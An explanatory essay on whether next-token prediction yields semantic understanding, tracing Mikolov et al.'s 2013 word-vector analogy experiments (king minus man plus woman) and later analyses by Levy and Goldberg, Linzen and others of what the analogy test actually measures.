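# Next-token prediction and semantic understanding: the word-vector evidence of Mikolov et al. and what followed

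## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. The large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini start out this way. Developers train them on an enormous body of text, repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the error in their predictions. Nobody gives them definitions or tells them which sentences are true. The finished systems can still answer questions and write working code, and researchers disagree about what they have learned. Some think a language model holds only a very large and detailed record of which words go together, while others think prediction on this scale has produced representations of what the text is about.

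*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the deflationary view before arguing against it. On this view, a large language model does much the same thing as an n-gram model, but at an unprecedented scale. An n-gram model counts sequences of n words and turns the counts into probabilities. For example, it can count how often "dog" and "cat" each follow the words "The best pet is a", which doesn't require any understanding of what a pet is.

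Much of the dispute predates today's chatbots and goes back to 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues represented words as lists of numbers and found that *king* minus *man* plus *woman* gives a result close to *queen*. In May and June 2022, a survey asked researchers in natural language processing whether language models understand language, and they split almost exactly in half. The Decoder reports 480 respondents, which the surveyors estimated was about five percent of the field's active authors. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still deeply divided after the release of ChatGPT.

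Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) reaches a related conclusion from the premise that what a word means on a given occasion depends on the speaker's intentions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued by contrast that predicting text well enough requires some grasp of whatever produced it. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, argue more cautiously that it is premature to rule out understanding.

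### Next-token prediction

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or pieces of words. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of a common tokenizer that divides "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with an identifying number. A token need not mean anything by itself. For simplicity, the examples below use whole words.

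Next-token prediction means training a model to give high probability to the token that actually comes next. In a textbook chapter, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token:

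loss = −log p(true next token)

If the text goes on with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it goes on with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. The loss is zero when the model gives the true token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training averages the loss over many positions in the text, then shifts every adjustable number in the model slightly in the direction that lowers the average. If the probability of "all" in this context rises to 0.60 after many such shifts, the loss there falls to about 0.51. At the next position the model receives the real text, whatever it predicted, and the procedure repeats.

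The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the true token. Two models that assign the same probabilities get the same loss even if they compute them in entirely different ways, so we can't infer from the simplicity of the objective how a model works internally. Beckmann and Queloz make this point against the argument that a system with such a basic task can only be doing something basic. For the same reason, a low loss doesn't prove that a model is doing anything sophisticated.

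Literal counting works poorly with long contexts. A bigram model predicts from a single preceding word, and a table can hold the counts it needs. Large language models, as Jurafsky and Martin note, predict from thousands or tens of thousands of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^47 possible sequences of just ten tokens, and hardly any of them will occur in a training text. A model that does well on unseen text must therefore apply something learned from its training sequences to new ones. Sceptics can accept this and fall back on a view that Beckmann and Queloz describe, that the model relies on a large collection of rules of thumb, each of which exploits some shallow correlation.

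Chatbots also go through further training. Jurafsky and Martin describe two later stages: instruction tuning, which trains the model on instructions paired with good responses, and preference alignment, which trains it to produce the kind of answer that human raters prefer. A chatbot's behaviour is therefore imperfect evidence of what a model learns from next-token prediction alone.

### The distributional hypothesis

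Linguists had reason to expect text alone to carry information about meaning well before computers could test the idea. *Distributional Structure* (Harris, 1954) defined the distribution of a word as the sum of its environments, meaning the other words that occur around it and their positions. Harris compared "oculist", "eye-doctor" and "lawyer". The first two occur in almost the same environments, apart from odd sentences such as "An oculist is just an eye-doctor under a fancier name". "Lawyer" shares some environments with them but rarely occurs in text about eye examinations. From cases like this, Harris concluded that words that differ more in meaning tend to differ more in distribution.

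The second classic statement comes from the British linguist J. R. Firth: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory, 1930-1955* (Firth, 1957) uses everyday examples. People write about milking cows and about cows giving milk, but nobody writes this about tigresses or lionesses, so the words that usually appear with "cow" already distinguish its meaning from those of "tigress" and "lioness".

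People now often use this idea, the distributional hypothesis, to justify learning meaning from text, but both Harris and Firth claimed less than that. Harris wrote that a linguist cannot list all the words that occur with a given word, or fully define its meaning from such a list. He added in a footnote that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had suggested the oculist example to him, did not believe anyone could establish correlations between differences in meaning and differences in distribution. Firth treated a word's companions as one level of meaning among several. Another was the "context of situation", which includes who is speaking, what they are doing, which objects are around them and what effect the words have. A model that learns from text has this information only to the extent that someone wrote it down.

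The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) describes the distributional hypothesis as a causal claim that similarity in meaning leads words to appear in similar contexts. Computational methods reverse this and infer meaning from contexts. That inference is useful but less secure, because words can appear in similar contexts for other reasons, as the opposites "hot" and "cold" do.

### Word vectors and cosine similarity

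To compare contexts by computer, one needs to turn them into numbers. A word vector, or embedding, is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a word. The simplest kind counts how often the word occurs near certain other words. In an invented example, "cat" occurs 3 times near "vet" and once near "garage", "dog" 6 times near "vet" and 3 times near "garage", and "truck" once near "vet" and 5 times near "garage". The vectors are (3, 1), (6, 3) and (1, 5), and one can draw them as arrows on paper.

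The usual measure of how close two such vectors are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the arrows. For vectors u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and |u| is the length of u. For "cat" and "dog" this gives (3×6 + 1×3) / (√10 × √45), or about 0.99. For "cat" and "truck" it gives about 0.50. Arrows that point the same way score 1 and arrows at right angles score 0. The length of the arrows drops out, which is convenient here, because "dog" has larger counts than "cat" merely by being the more frequent word in this toy text.

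Real word vectors have dozens to thousands of entries, usually set by a training procedure rather than by counting. Word2vec, the family of methods behind the 2013 results, learns its vectors by predicting words from nearby words on both sides, a task closely related to next-token prediction but not the same. In a large language model, the word vectors are among the many numbers that training adjusts to lower the loss. Word2vec has a single vector for "mouse", which covers both the animal and the computer device. A transformer, the type of network used in modern language models, starts with one such vector for each token, then revises it layer by layer based on the preceding text. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may at first carry features of both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier.

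### Probes and interventions

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while it processes a text. They are numerous and unlabeled, so researchers need a way to find out whether they reflect a given property, such as the truth of a statement. One way is to train a probe, a small model that reads the property from another model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2024 experiment in which Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler ran true and false statements through Llama-3-8B, a small language model, and trained a linear probe on the activations. With some preprocessing, the probe used layer 12 to distinguish true from false statements in a test set with 94% accuracy.

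A result like this shows that the activations contain the information and that a weighted sum can extract it, but not whether the model uses it when predicting the next token. A probe is also a trained model, and a powerful enough one may compute the property from activations that hold it only indirectly.

An intervention tests whether a model uses an activation. The experimenter changes the activation and checks whether the output changes as predicted. The best-known example involves a feature, which is a pattern of activity across many neurons that corresponds to one recognisable concept. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active for the Golden Gate Bridge, both in text in several languages and in pictures. Beckmann and Queloz recount that when the researchers forced this feature to ten times its normal maximum and a user asked the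 model about its physical form, the answer was that it was the bridge.

So the feature clearly affects the output. It is less clear what else we can conclude, because ten times the maximum is far above any value that occurs in ordinary operation. In a more demanding test, researchers would replace one ordinary value with another and predict the specific change that should follow. Beckmann and Queloz adopt a similar standard from recent philosophical work. By this standard, a feature represents something only if it plays a causal role in the model's behaviour towards that thing and the way the model uses it helps to explain why the model succeeds.

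### Three claims about understanding

People who say that a language model has gone "beyond correlation" may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for each is different.

The weakest is that the model holds more than pairwise co-occurrence statistics, which count how often each pair of words appears within the same short window of text. These counts are the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". The claim is true of any model that keeps track of word order, and also of one that has merely memorised long passages. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that imitates intelligence by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. The table holds far more than pairwise counts, but hardly anyone would say that the machine understands.

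A stronger claim is that the model represents latent variables and uses them to predict new cases. A latent variable is something unobserved that affects which words appear, such as the season a text is about. Suppose that half of all texts are about winter and half about summer, that "scarf" appears in 20% of the winter texts and "sledge" in 10%, and that neither appears in the summer texts. If the two words occur independently within the winter texts, they will still appear together in 1% of all texts (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1), twice the 0.5% expected if they were independent across all texts. A program could store this excess for each pair of words, which for 10,000 words means about 50 million numbers. It could instead store how often each word occurs in each season, which takes only 20,000 numbers, and calculate the rest. After "toboggan" has appeared in a few winter texts, this second program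 can also predict that it will appear near "scarf", even if the two have never appeared together.

Blockhead holds more than pairwise counts but has no latent variables, so evidence that a model holds more than pairwise counts is not yet evidence of latent variables. A model can also find some latent variables from pairwise counts alone. The lecture *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* (2026) gives the example of "grape" and "vineyard". If one compresses a table of co-occurrence counts, keeping only its most important patterns, the two words end up close together even if they never occur side by side, because both occur with "wine" and "harvest".

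This is why "correlation or understanding?" is a poor way to put the question. The season in the example comes only from co-occurrence statistics, yet it is a fact about the year rather than about any pair of words. Beckmann and Queloz go further and say that any model that learns to predict sequences from a complex process will use latent variables, and that efficient compression requires these to correlate with the variables in the process. If they are right, the useful questions are which variables a given model has learned, how accurately, and whether it relies on them when familiar word patterns are absent.

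The third claim is that the model's words refer, meaning that they stand for things in the world. The OECS illustrates reference with the sentence "The cat is sleeping", spoken on a particular afternoon in November 2025 about a cat called Lola. The speaker's situation determines that the sentence is about Lola, since the words alone could describe any cat. Even if a model held every useful latent variable about cats and predicted sentences about them perfectly, that would not settle whether its word "cat" refers to any animal. Models that process images along with text complicate the matter because they can produce quite accurate captions, but the OECS considers the issue unresolved for them too. The king and queen result is, at most, evidence about latent variables. It suggests that the vectors encode gender in a way that carries over from one pair of words to another, but it has no bearing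 on whether "queen" refers to a queen.

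## The 2013 word-vector experiments

People often cite three 2013 papers, all with Tomas Mikolov as first author, as if they were a single source for the king and queen result. The king and queen equation came from a model that predicts the next word, but the high test scores that made word vectors popular came mostly from models trained on a different task.

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) reported the equation in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, using vectors from a recurrent network. Such a network processes a text one word at a time, combining each word with a running summary of the earlier ones, called the hidden state. It uses the result to predict the next token, which in this case is a whole word. Each word has its own set of weights leading into the network, and the researchers used these weights as the word's vector. They found that *king* minus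 *man* plus *woman* gave a vector "very close to" that of *queen*, although they had given the network no explicit information about gender.

Their analogy questions, however, were all about grammatical forms, such as *big* and *biggest*. The Association for Computational Linguistics' reference page *Analogy (State of the art)* lists 8,000 of them, and the vectors answered almost 40% correctly. To test meaning, the researchers used SemEval-2012 Task 2, a public contest in which a system ranks word pairs by how well they fit a given relation. Their method beat the best earlier systems.

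*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the two word2vec models, CBOW and skip-gram, and a larger test that also covers meaning. It mentions king and queen only as a known result from the recurrent network. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) then added a faster training method called negative sampling, vectors for whole phrases, and sums of word vectors, such as *Germany* plus *capital*.

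### How CBOW and skip-gram learn

Most of the computing time in a neural language model went into its hidden layer, between the word vectors and the prediction. Mikolov et al. removed this layer in word2vec. They accepted that the simpler models might represent the data less precisely, and hoped to compensate by training on far more text.

In the sentence "The queen opened parliament yesterday", a window of two words on each side of "opened" contains "the", "queen", "parliament" and "yesterday". CBOW, short for continuous bag of words, predicts "opened" from the average of these four words' vectors. It is called a "bag" because the average ignores word order. Skip-gram does the reverse, using the vector for "opened" to predict each of the four neighbours separately. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) describes a window of k words on each side as giving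 CBOW a single task and skip-gram 2k distinct ones.

The best CBOW models used four words on each side. Skip-gram used up to ten. For each word in the text, the program drew a random number R from 1 to 10 and predicted the R words before it and the R words after it. It therefore always predicted adjacent words, but predicted a word ten places away only one time in ten. On average, the model made 11 predictions per word of text, compared with one for a model that predicts only the next word.

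Skip-gram gives every word two vectors, an input vector v for when it is the word in the middle and an output vector u for when it is a neighbour to predict. The probability of finding word c near word w is

p(c | w) = exp(u_c · v_w) / Σ exp(u_x · v_w)

where the sum runs over every word x in the vocabulary. Training raises the logarithm of this probability for the neighbours that really occur, which is the same loss that language models use, applied to a different target. Suppose "king" and "queen" both often occur near "throne" and "crowned". Training then pulls both input vectors towards the same output vectors, and they end up close to each other. Nothing in the formula mentions analogies or offsets.

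The sum at the bottom is expensive, since a vocabulary may hold anything from a hundred thousand to ten million words. The word2vec paper avoided it with a method called hierarchical softmax, which places the words at the ends of a branching tree and replaces one choice among a million words with about twenty choices between two branches. Negative sampling, from the phrase paper, goes further and gives up on calculating the probabilities. For each real pair of neighbours, the program draws k "noise" words at random and trains the model to tell the real neighbour from the noise. It maximises

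log σ(u_c · v_w) + Σ log σ(−u_n · v_w)

where the sum runs over the k noise words n, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose that u · v is 0 for the real pair "opened" and "parliament", and 1 for "opened" and the noise word "banana". Then σ is 0.5 for the real pair, where it should be close to 1, and 0.73 for the noise pair, where it should be close to 0. The program therefore adds 0.5 times the output vector of "parliament" to the vector for "opened" and subtracts 0.73 times the output vector of "banana", both scaled down by a small learning rate. The updates shrink as the errors do. Mikolov and colleagues found that 5 to 20 noise words per real pair worked well on small datasets, and that 2 to 5 could be enough on large ones.

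They also discarded many occurrences of the most common words before training. They dropped each occurrence of a word with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the text and t is about 0.00001. For a word that makes up 5% of the text, as "the" might, this removes about 98.6% of occurrences. Words with a share below t are always kept. They reasoned that the model learns more from seeing "France" near "Paris" than from seeing "France" near "the".

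With negative sampling, word2vec learns only to separate real pairs of neighbouring words from random ones, and doesn't estimate the probability of words. In the phrase paper, Mikolov et al. say that they wanted good vectors and that approximating the true probabilities was unimportant to them. The following year, other researchers showed that what the method learns can be described fairly simply in terms of co-occurrence counts.

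### The offset method and the Google test

An analogy question gives three words and asks for a fourth, as in "man is to woman as king is to what?" Write the known pair as a and a*, the third word as b and the expected answer as b*. The program calculates

x = v(a*) − v(a) + v(b)

and then the cosine similarity between x and every word in the vocabulary. It discards a, a* and b from the search, a rule that later checks found to matter a great deal, and answers with the most similar word that remains.

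In an invented example with vectors of two numbers each, *man* is (1, −2), *woman* is (1, 2), *king* is (6, −2) and *queen* is (5, 3). The offset from *man* to *woman* is (0, 4). Adding it to *king* gives (6, 2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with *queen*, 0.80 with *king* and 0.71 with *woman*. The result doesn't have to match any word's vector exactly, as long as it is closer in direction to the right word's vector than to any other. It is far from obvious that this should ever work with real vectors, which have several hundred numbers each, and with tens of thousands of words to choose from.

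Mikolov and colleagues built a test of 8,869 semantic and 10,675 syntactic questions, which researchers now call the Google analogy test set. The semantic questions fall into five categories: common capital cities, all capital cities, currencies, American cities and their states, and man–woman pairs such as *brother* and *sister*. The nine syntactic categories include plurals, past tenses and comparatives. Mikolov's team listed word pairs by hand and combined them to form questions. A list of 68 American cities, for instance, yielded about 2,500 questions. The team left out multi-word names, such as New York.

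An answer is correct only if it is exactly the expected word, so synonyms count as mistakes. A program guessing at random from a vocabulary of 82,000 words would almost never be right, so even a score of 9% is far above chance.

The semantic questions cover less than their name implies, though. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, point out that the two categories of capital cities test the same relation and together make up 56.72% of the semantic questions. Another 2,500 or so are about American cities, which leaves only about 15% for currencies and man–woman pairs. A semantic score on the Google test therefore mostly measures geography, and a model could do well while failing most questions of the king and queen type.

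### The comparison at 640 dimensions

The most informative experiment in the word2vec paper compares four models trained on the same 320 million words, each with vectors of 640 numbers. Two predict the next word. One is a recurrent network of the kind already described, which took about eight weeks to train on a single processor. The other is a feedforward network, which has no running memory and takes the previous eight words as input. The table's last column gives accuracy on the grammar-only questions from the paper that introduced the king and queen equation.

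| Model | What it predicts | Semantic | Syntactic | Grammar-only set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | The next word, from a running summary of earlier words | 9% | 36% | 35% |
| Feedforward network | The next word, from the previous 8 words | 23% | 53% | 47% |
| CBOW | The middle word, from 4 words on each side | 24% | 64% | 61% |
| Skip-gram | Up to 10 words on each side, from the middle word | 55% | 59% | 56% |

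The two next-word predictors have the two lowest scores in every column. On the semantic questions, the recurrent network comes last by a wide margin, and the feedforward network finishes a point behind CBOW. Skip-gram, which predicts neighbours on both sides, gets more than twice the semantic score of any other model. Discussions of language models often overlook that word2vec's analogy scores come from models trained on a different task from next-token prediction. The next-word predictors in the same table provide weaker evidence of what next-token prediction can learn.

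The four models differ in too many ways at once to show that next-word prediction is bad for learning meaning. CBOW predicts a word from the four words on each side and the feedforward network predicts one from the eight words before it, yet their semantic scores are nearly equal. CBOW and skip-gram both use words on both sides, but their scores are 31 points apart. Access to both sides therefore can't by itself explain why skip-gram scored higher than the rest. Skip-gram also had a wider window and made a separate prediction for each neighbour, and unlike the next-word predictors it had no hidden layer. Mikolov and colleagues attribute the recurrent network's poor result to the hidden layer, to which its word vectors connect directly.

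In *Redefining Context Windows for Word Embedding Models* (2017), Lison and Kutuzov come closer to isolating the effect of direction. They trained only skip-gram models, some predicting only the words to the left, some only the words to the right and some both. With about 4 billion words of news text, average accuracy on the semantic part of the Google test was 64% for left windows, 65% for right windows and 68% for both. With about 700 million words of film and television subtitles, it was 35%, 35% and 45%. Lison and Kutuzov think the two-sided windows did better mainly because they contain twice as many words. Looking only to the right therefore lowered accuracy by about 3 points with the larger corpus and 10 with the smaller, far less than the 46-point gap between skip-gram and the recurrent network. A skip-gram model with a right-hand window is still not a language model, because it predicts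 several later words from a single word and ignores everything before that word.

Training details can also change these scores a lot. In the phrase paper, Mikolov and colleagues trained skip-gram with hierarchical softmax on a billion words of news, and it scored 40% on the semantic questions. When they discarded most occurrences of the most common words, the same model scored 59%, with the same prediction task and vector size.

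A programming error may have made CBOW look worse than it is. İrsoy, Benton and Stratos (2020), in *Corrected CBOW Performs as well as Skip-gram*, found that the widely used public code for CBOW with negative sampling multiplied the updates to the context words' vectors by the number of words in the context, which made them too large. On a mixed set of analogy questions, their own skip-gram vectors scored 80.2%, CBOW with the error 76.8% and CBOW without it 82.1%. CBOW used hierarchical softmax in the 2013 table, so the error doesn't directly explain the 31-point gap between CBOW and skip-gram there, but the finding makes it harder to attribute that gap to the two objectives.

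Another reason for caution about the ranking is that the analogy test examines only the word vectors, whereas a recurrent network can store much of what it has learned in the connections of its hidden layer. The word2vec paper also reports results on a sentence completion test of 1,040 sentences, each missing one word, with five candidates for each gap. Vectors from a recurrent network did worst on the analogies, but a combination of recurrent networks had scored 55.4% on this test, compared with 48.0% for skip-gram, which was slightly below an older method based on word counts. Combining skip-gram with the recurrent networks gave 58.9%, the best result at the time, so each had evidently learned something that the other had not.

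### More data, larger vectors and more examples

The simpler models took much less computation to train, which allowed Mikolov and colleagues to use 6 billion words of Google News. Their best run, a skip-gram model with vectors of 1,000 numbers, answered 65.6% of the questions correctly, with 66.1% on the semantic part and 65.1% on the syntactic part. CBOW with vectors of the same size scored 57.3% on the semantic part and 68.9% on the syntactic part. Its semantic score was only about nine points below skip-gram's, so much of CBOW's weakness in the smaller comparison disappeared with more text and larger vectors.

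The next-word predictor improved too. A feedforward network trained on the same 6 billion words, with vectors of only 100 numbers, reached 34.2% on the semantic questions and 64.5% on the syntactic ones, nearly matching skip-gram on the latter. The researchers judged that training it with 1,000-number vectors would take too long, so its accuracy at that size is unknown. Even the small version took about 14 days on 180 processor cores, roughly eight times the computing used for the large skip-gram model. The word2vec models thus owed part of their lead to needing less computing, which made it practical to train them at a size that nobody had tried with a next-word predictor.

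The printed examples come from a smaller skip-gram model, trained on 783 million words. Many are impressive. Given France and Paris, the model returned Rome for Italy, Tokyo for Japan and even Tallahassee, a state capital, for Florida. Given Einstein and *scientist*, it returned *painter* for Picasso. But Mikolov et al. estimate that the examples would score only about 60% under the exact-match rule. Given *big* and *bigger*, for example, the model wrongly returned *larger* for *small*. Given copper and its chemical symbol, Cu, it returned Zn for zinc and Au for gold, but *plutonium* for uranium. Given Berlusconi and his first name, Silvio, it returned *Medvedev* for Putin, and given Japan and *sushi*, it returned *tapas* for France.

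*Larger* has the right grammatical form but the wrong meaning. For *plutonium* and *Medvedev*, the model seems to have missed the relation entirely and returned a word that often appears in the same articles. The method is prone to this mistake because it includes the input word's vector in the calculation. With uranium, for example, this favors any word close to uranium unless the offset is large and accurate enough to outweigh that closeness.

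When the researchers averaged the offsets from ten example pairs instead of using just one, the accuracy of their best models rose by about 10 percentage points. A plausible explanation is that each offset mixes the relation with peculiarities of its pair. The offset from *man* to *woman*, for example, reflects gender but also the use of "man" to mean humanity in general. If the peculiarities of the ten pairs are unrelated, averaging shrinks them by a factor of about three (√10) and leaves the common part intact. The improvement suggests that many pairs share a direction and that one pair gives only a noisy estimate of it.

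### Phrases and sums

A vector for each single word doesn't work well for names. "Canada" and "Air" don't combine into the airline Air Canada, and the Boston Globe isn't a globe. The phrase paper therefore looked for words that occur together unusually often, using the score

score(a, b) = (count(ab) − δ) / (count(a) × count(b))

where count(ab) is how often b directly follows a, and δ is a constant that keeps very rare pairs from scoring highly. If a pair scored above a threshold, the program treated it as a single token, and repeated passes over the text built up longer names such as "Toronto Maple Leafs". Mikolov and colleagues tested the phrase vectors on 3,218 analogies about newspapers, sports teams, airlines and company executives. With about 33 billion words of training text, the best model answered 72% correctly. With 6 billion words it answered 66%.

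The same paper reports that adding two vectors often gives a sensible result. The nearest token to *Vietnam* plus *capital* was *Hanoi*, and the nearest to *Czech* plus *currency* was *koruna*. For *Russian* plus *river*, the nearest was *Moscow*, with *Volga River* second.

The explanation offered for this is entirely about neighbouring words. A word's vector determines which words the model expects nearby, and because the formula for the probability contains an exponential, adding two vectors multiplies the corresponding expectations:

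exp(u · (v₁ + v₂)) = exp(u · v₁) × exp(u · v₂)

Suppose that the vector for *Russian* gives the neighbours "Caspian" and "Kremlin" a probability of 0.02 each, and that the vector for *river* gives "Caspian" 0.02 and "Kremlin" 0.0001. The products are 0.0004 for "Caspian" and 0.000002 for "Kremlin", so the sum of the vectors favours "Caspian" over "Kremlin" by a factor of 200. A neighbour remains likely only if both words make it likely. *Volga River* tends to have such neighbours, so its vector lies close to the sum. This accounts for the result without assuming that the model represents anything about rivers or Russia beyond the words that surround their names.

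### What the authors claimed and what others made of it

Most of the claims in the technical papers are modest. Mikolov and colleagues present the analogy test as a measure of the quality of word vectors, and expect vectors that score higher to be more useful in applications such as machine translation and question answering. "Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality" makes stronger claims. It includes a two-dimensional plot in which countries and their capitals line up, and stresses that the training included no supervised information about what a capital city is. Its introduction also suggests that simple arithmetic on vectors can yield "a non-obvious degree of language understanding". The paper later explains sums of vectors in terms of products of neighbour probabilities, an explanation that someone who doubts the model understands language could accept.

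The public announcement was much less cautious. Google's *Learning the meaning behind words* (2013), a blog post by Mikolov, Ilya Sutskever and Quoc Le, described word2vec as a toolkit that "aims to learn the meaning behind words" and said it "understands" that Paris is related to France as Berlin is to Germany. The evidence was the offset between the vectors. The post did not address whether a regular offset amounts to understanding, and many readers took "understands" literally.

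The equation also changed as it spread. The recurrent-network paper had a vector "very close to" *queen*, while the word2vec paper had *queen* as the closest word. By 2016, Gladkova and colleagues quoted "king - man + woman = queen", with an equals sign, as a frequently cited example of the Google test. The example came from a next-word predictor and predated that test, but by then it had become associated with the test and with the much better scores of skip-gram.

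The phrase paper argues that support for vector addition and subtraction extends beyond nearly linear models such as skip-gram. Mikolov and colleagues say that recurrent networks are highly non-linear and that their vectors also improve on the analogy test as training data increases. They cite the word2vec paper for this, but both recurrent networks in that paper's tables were trained on 320 million words, and their vectors differed in size. The feedforward network is better support. It has a non-linear hidden layer and predicts only the next word, and with 6 billion words of training text it beat its earlier semantic score by 11 points, even though its vectors were less than a sixth of the size.

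## Checks of the analogy test

From 2014 onwards, several researchers checked whether success on the analogy test shows that word vectors encode a relation such as gender as a direction. In the test, a program adds the offset from *man* to *woman* to *king*, and passes if the word nearest to the result is *queen*. The researchers found that a program can pass even when the offset from *man* to *woman* has little in common with the offset from *king* to *queen*, and that some relations hold up much better than others under stricter measures.

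### The offset method as a sum of similarities

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, used a little algebra to show what gives a word a high score. Mikolov et al. had scaled all their vectors to length 1, which makes the cosine similarity of two vectors equal to u · v. For a candidate answer x, this gives

cos(x, king − man + woman) = (x · king − x · man + x · woman) / |king − man + woman|

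The bottom of the fraction is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The program therefore chooses the word with the highest value of

cos(x, king) + cos(x, woman) − cos(x, man)

The analogy test gives a word a higher score for being similar to *king* and *woman* and a lower score for being similar to *man*. *Queen* can score well because the offset from *king* to *queen* is parallel to the offset from *man* to *woman*, or simply because *queen* is very similar to *king*.

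In an invented example, *queen* has a similarity of 0.65 with *king*, 0.30 with *woman* and 0.20 with *man*, so it scores 0.65 + 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.75. *King* has a similarity of 1.00 with itself, 0.15 with *woman* and 0.25 with *man*, so it scores 1.00 + 0.15 − 0.25 = 0.90. *King* has the higher score, and the program answers *queen* only because it excludes the words in the question from the possible answers.

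Rearranging the two scores shows when the rule would be unnecessary. *Queen* beats *king* if

(queen − king) · (woman − man) > 1 − cos(queen, king)

The left side grows as the two offsets become longer and closer to parallel, and the right side is the distance between *king* and *queen*. In the example, the left side is 0.20 and the right side is 0.35. If both offsets have the same length, the condition is that their cosine similarity exceeds 0.5, which means the angle between them is less than 60 degrees. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) reach essentially the same condition in *Analogies minus analogy test* and find that offsets in real word vectors usually fail it.

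Another weakness of the sum is that one large similarity can outweigh the other two. Levy and Goldberg give the question "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?" In one set of vectors, Iraq is more similar to England than Mosul is, by 0.049 to 0.031. But Mosul is more similar to Baghdad, by 0.244 to 0.206, and this larger difference gives Mosul the higher total score, 0.244 to 0.217. Levy and Goldberg therefore proposed multiplying the similarities to England and Baghdad and dividing by the similarity to London, which puts Iraq ahead by 0.259 to 0.236.

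Levy and Goldberg tried ignoring the similarities and choosing the word whose offset from *king* is most nearly parallel to the offset from *man* to *woman*. With word2vec vectors, accuracy on the Google test fell from 62.7% to 14.5%. They explain that direction alone is likely to lead to something female, but not necessarily to anything royal. Some similarity to *king* is therefore a legitimate part of the answer. In the SemEval contest, where the candidate pairs are already related, comparing directions worked better than the usual method, by 44.8% to 38.5%.

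### The same analogies from plain counts

Levy and Goldberg also tested whether solving analogies requires a neural network. They trained skip-gram vectors of 600 numbers on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. From the same text they built count vectors, in which each entry stands for one neighbouring word in one position, such as "majesty" immediately before the word. The entry is the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of the ratio of how often the two co-occur to how often they would if they were independent, with negative values replaced by zero. Each count vector has roughly 758,000 entries, of which the median word has 415 that are nonzero.

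With the original formula, word2vec scored 62.7% on the Google test, against 45.1% for the count vectors. With the multiplication formula, the count vectors did slightly better on that test, at 68.2% against 66.7%, while word2vec led 59.1% to 56.8% on the grammar-only questions from the first 2013 paper. Levy and Goldberg concluded that word2vec preserves patterns already present in the co-occurrence counts rather than discovering new ones.

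The two kinds of vector did well on somewhat different relations. The count vectors were better at geography, with 99.4% on common capitals against 90.5% for word2vec. Word2vec was better at family pairs such as *brother* and *sister*, with 76.5% against 60.1%. Neither reached 15% on currencies. Many of the errors came from the program giving the same word repeatedly. With the word2vec vectors, it wrongly answered "Fresno" to 82 of the questions about cities and states.

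Count vectors have the advantage of being readable. Levy and Goldberg multiplied the entries for *woman* and *queen* to find the contexts the two words share. The highest-scoring contexts were mostly names of historical queens, and the most common included "she", "her" and many women's first names. So the counts do contain something that corresponds to gender, spread over many contexts. This is compatible with gender being a latent variable. But an analogy score can't show that learned vectors hold more than pairwise counts, because the counts alone produce much the same score.

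### Getting the answer without the offset

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured how much of the accuracy comes from the offset. He trained three sets of skip-gram vectors on web pages and Wikipedia, with windows of two, five and ten words on each side, and evaluated them on the 14 categories of the Google test. With the five-word window, he also allowed answers that repeated a word from the question. The program then returned b, the word corresponding to *king*, in 93% of cases and a*, the word corresponding to *woman*, in another 5%, so at most 2% of its answers were correct.

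He then restored the exclusion rule and compared the offset method with simpler baselines. One leaves out the example pair and returns the nearest neighbour of b. Another leaves out only a and returns the word most similar to a* and b together. The last two columns here are calculated from the gaps Linzen reports between each baseline and the offset method.

| Window on each side | Offset method | Ignoring a | Nearest neighbour of b |
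|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 53% | 12% | 11% |
| 5 words | 60% | 31% | 24% |
| 10 words | 58% | 32% | 25% |

With the wider windows, a program that isn't given *man* gets more than half of the full method's score. The two-word window has the lowest accuracy but beats the baselines by the widest margin, so it provides the best evidence of regular offsets.

The contrast is even sharper between individual relations than in the category averages. For plurals, the nearest neighbour of b was correct 70% of the time with the five-word window. *Bananas* is so close to *banana* that a program can find it without a direction for "plural". When Linzen subtracted the offset instead of adding it, he still got 45% of the plurals right. The baselines did poorly on superlatives such as *bad* and *worst*, so the offset must contribute most of the accuracy there. The offset method beat the baselines in every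 category, though sometimes only slightly.

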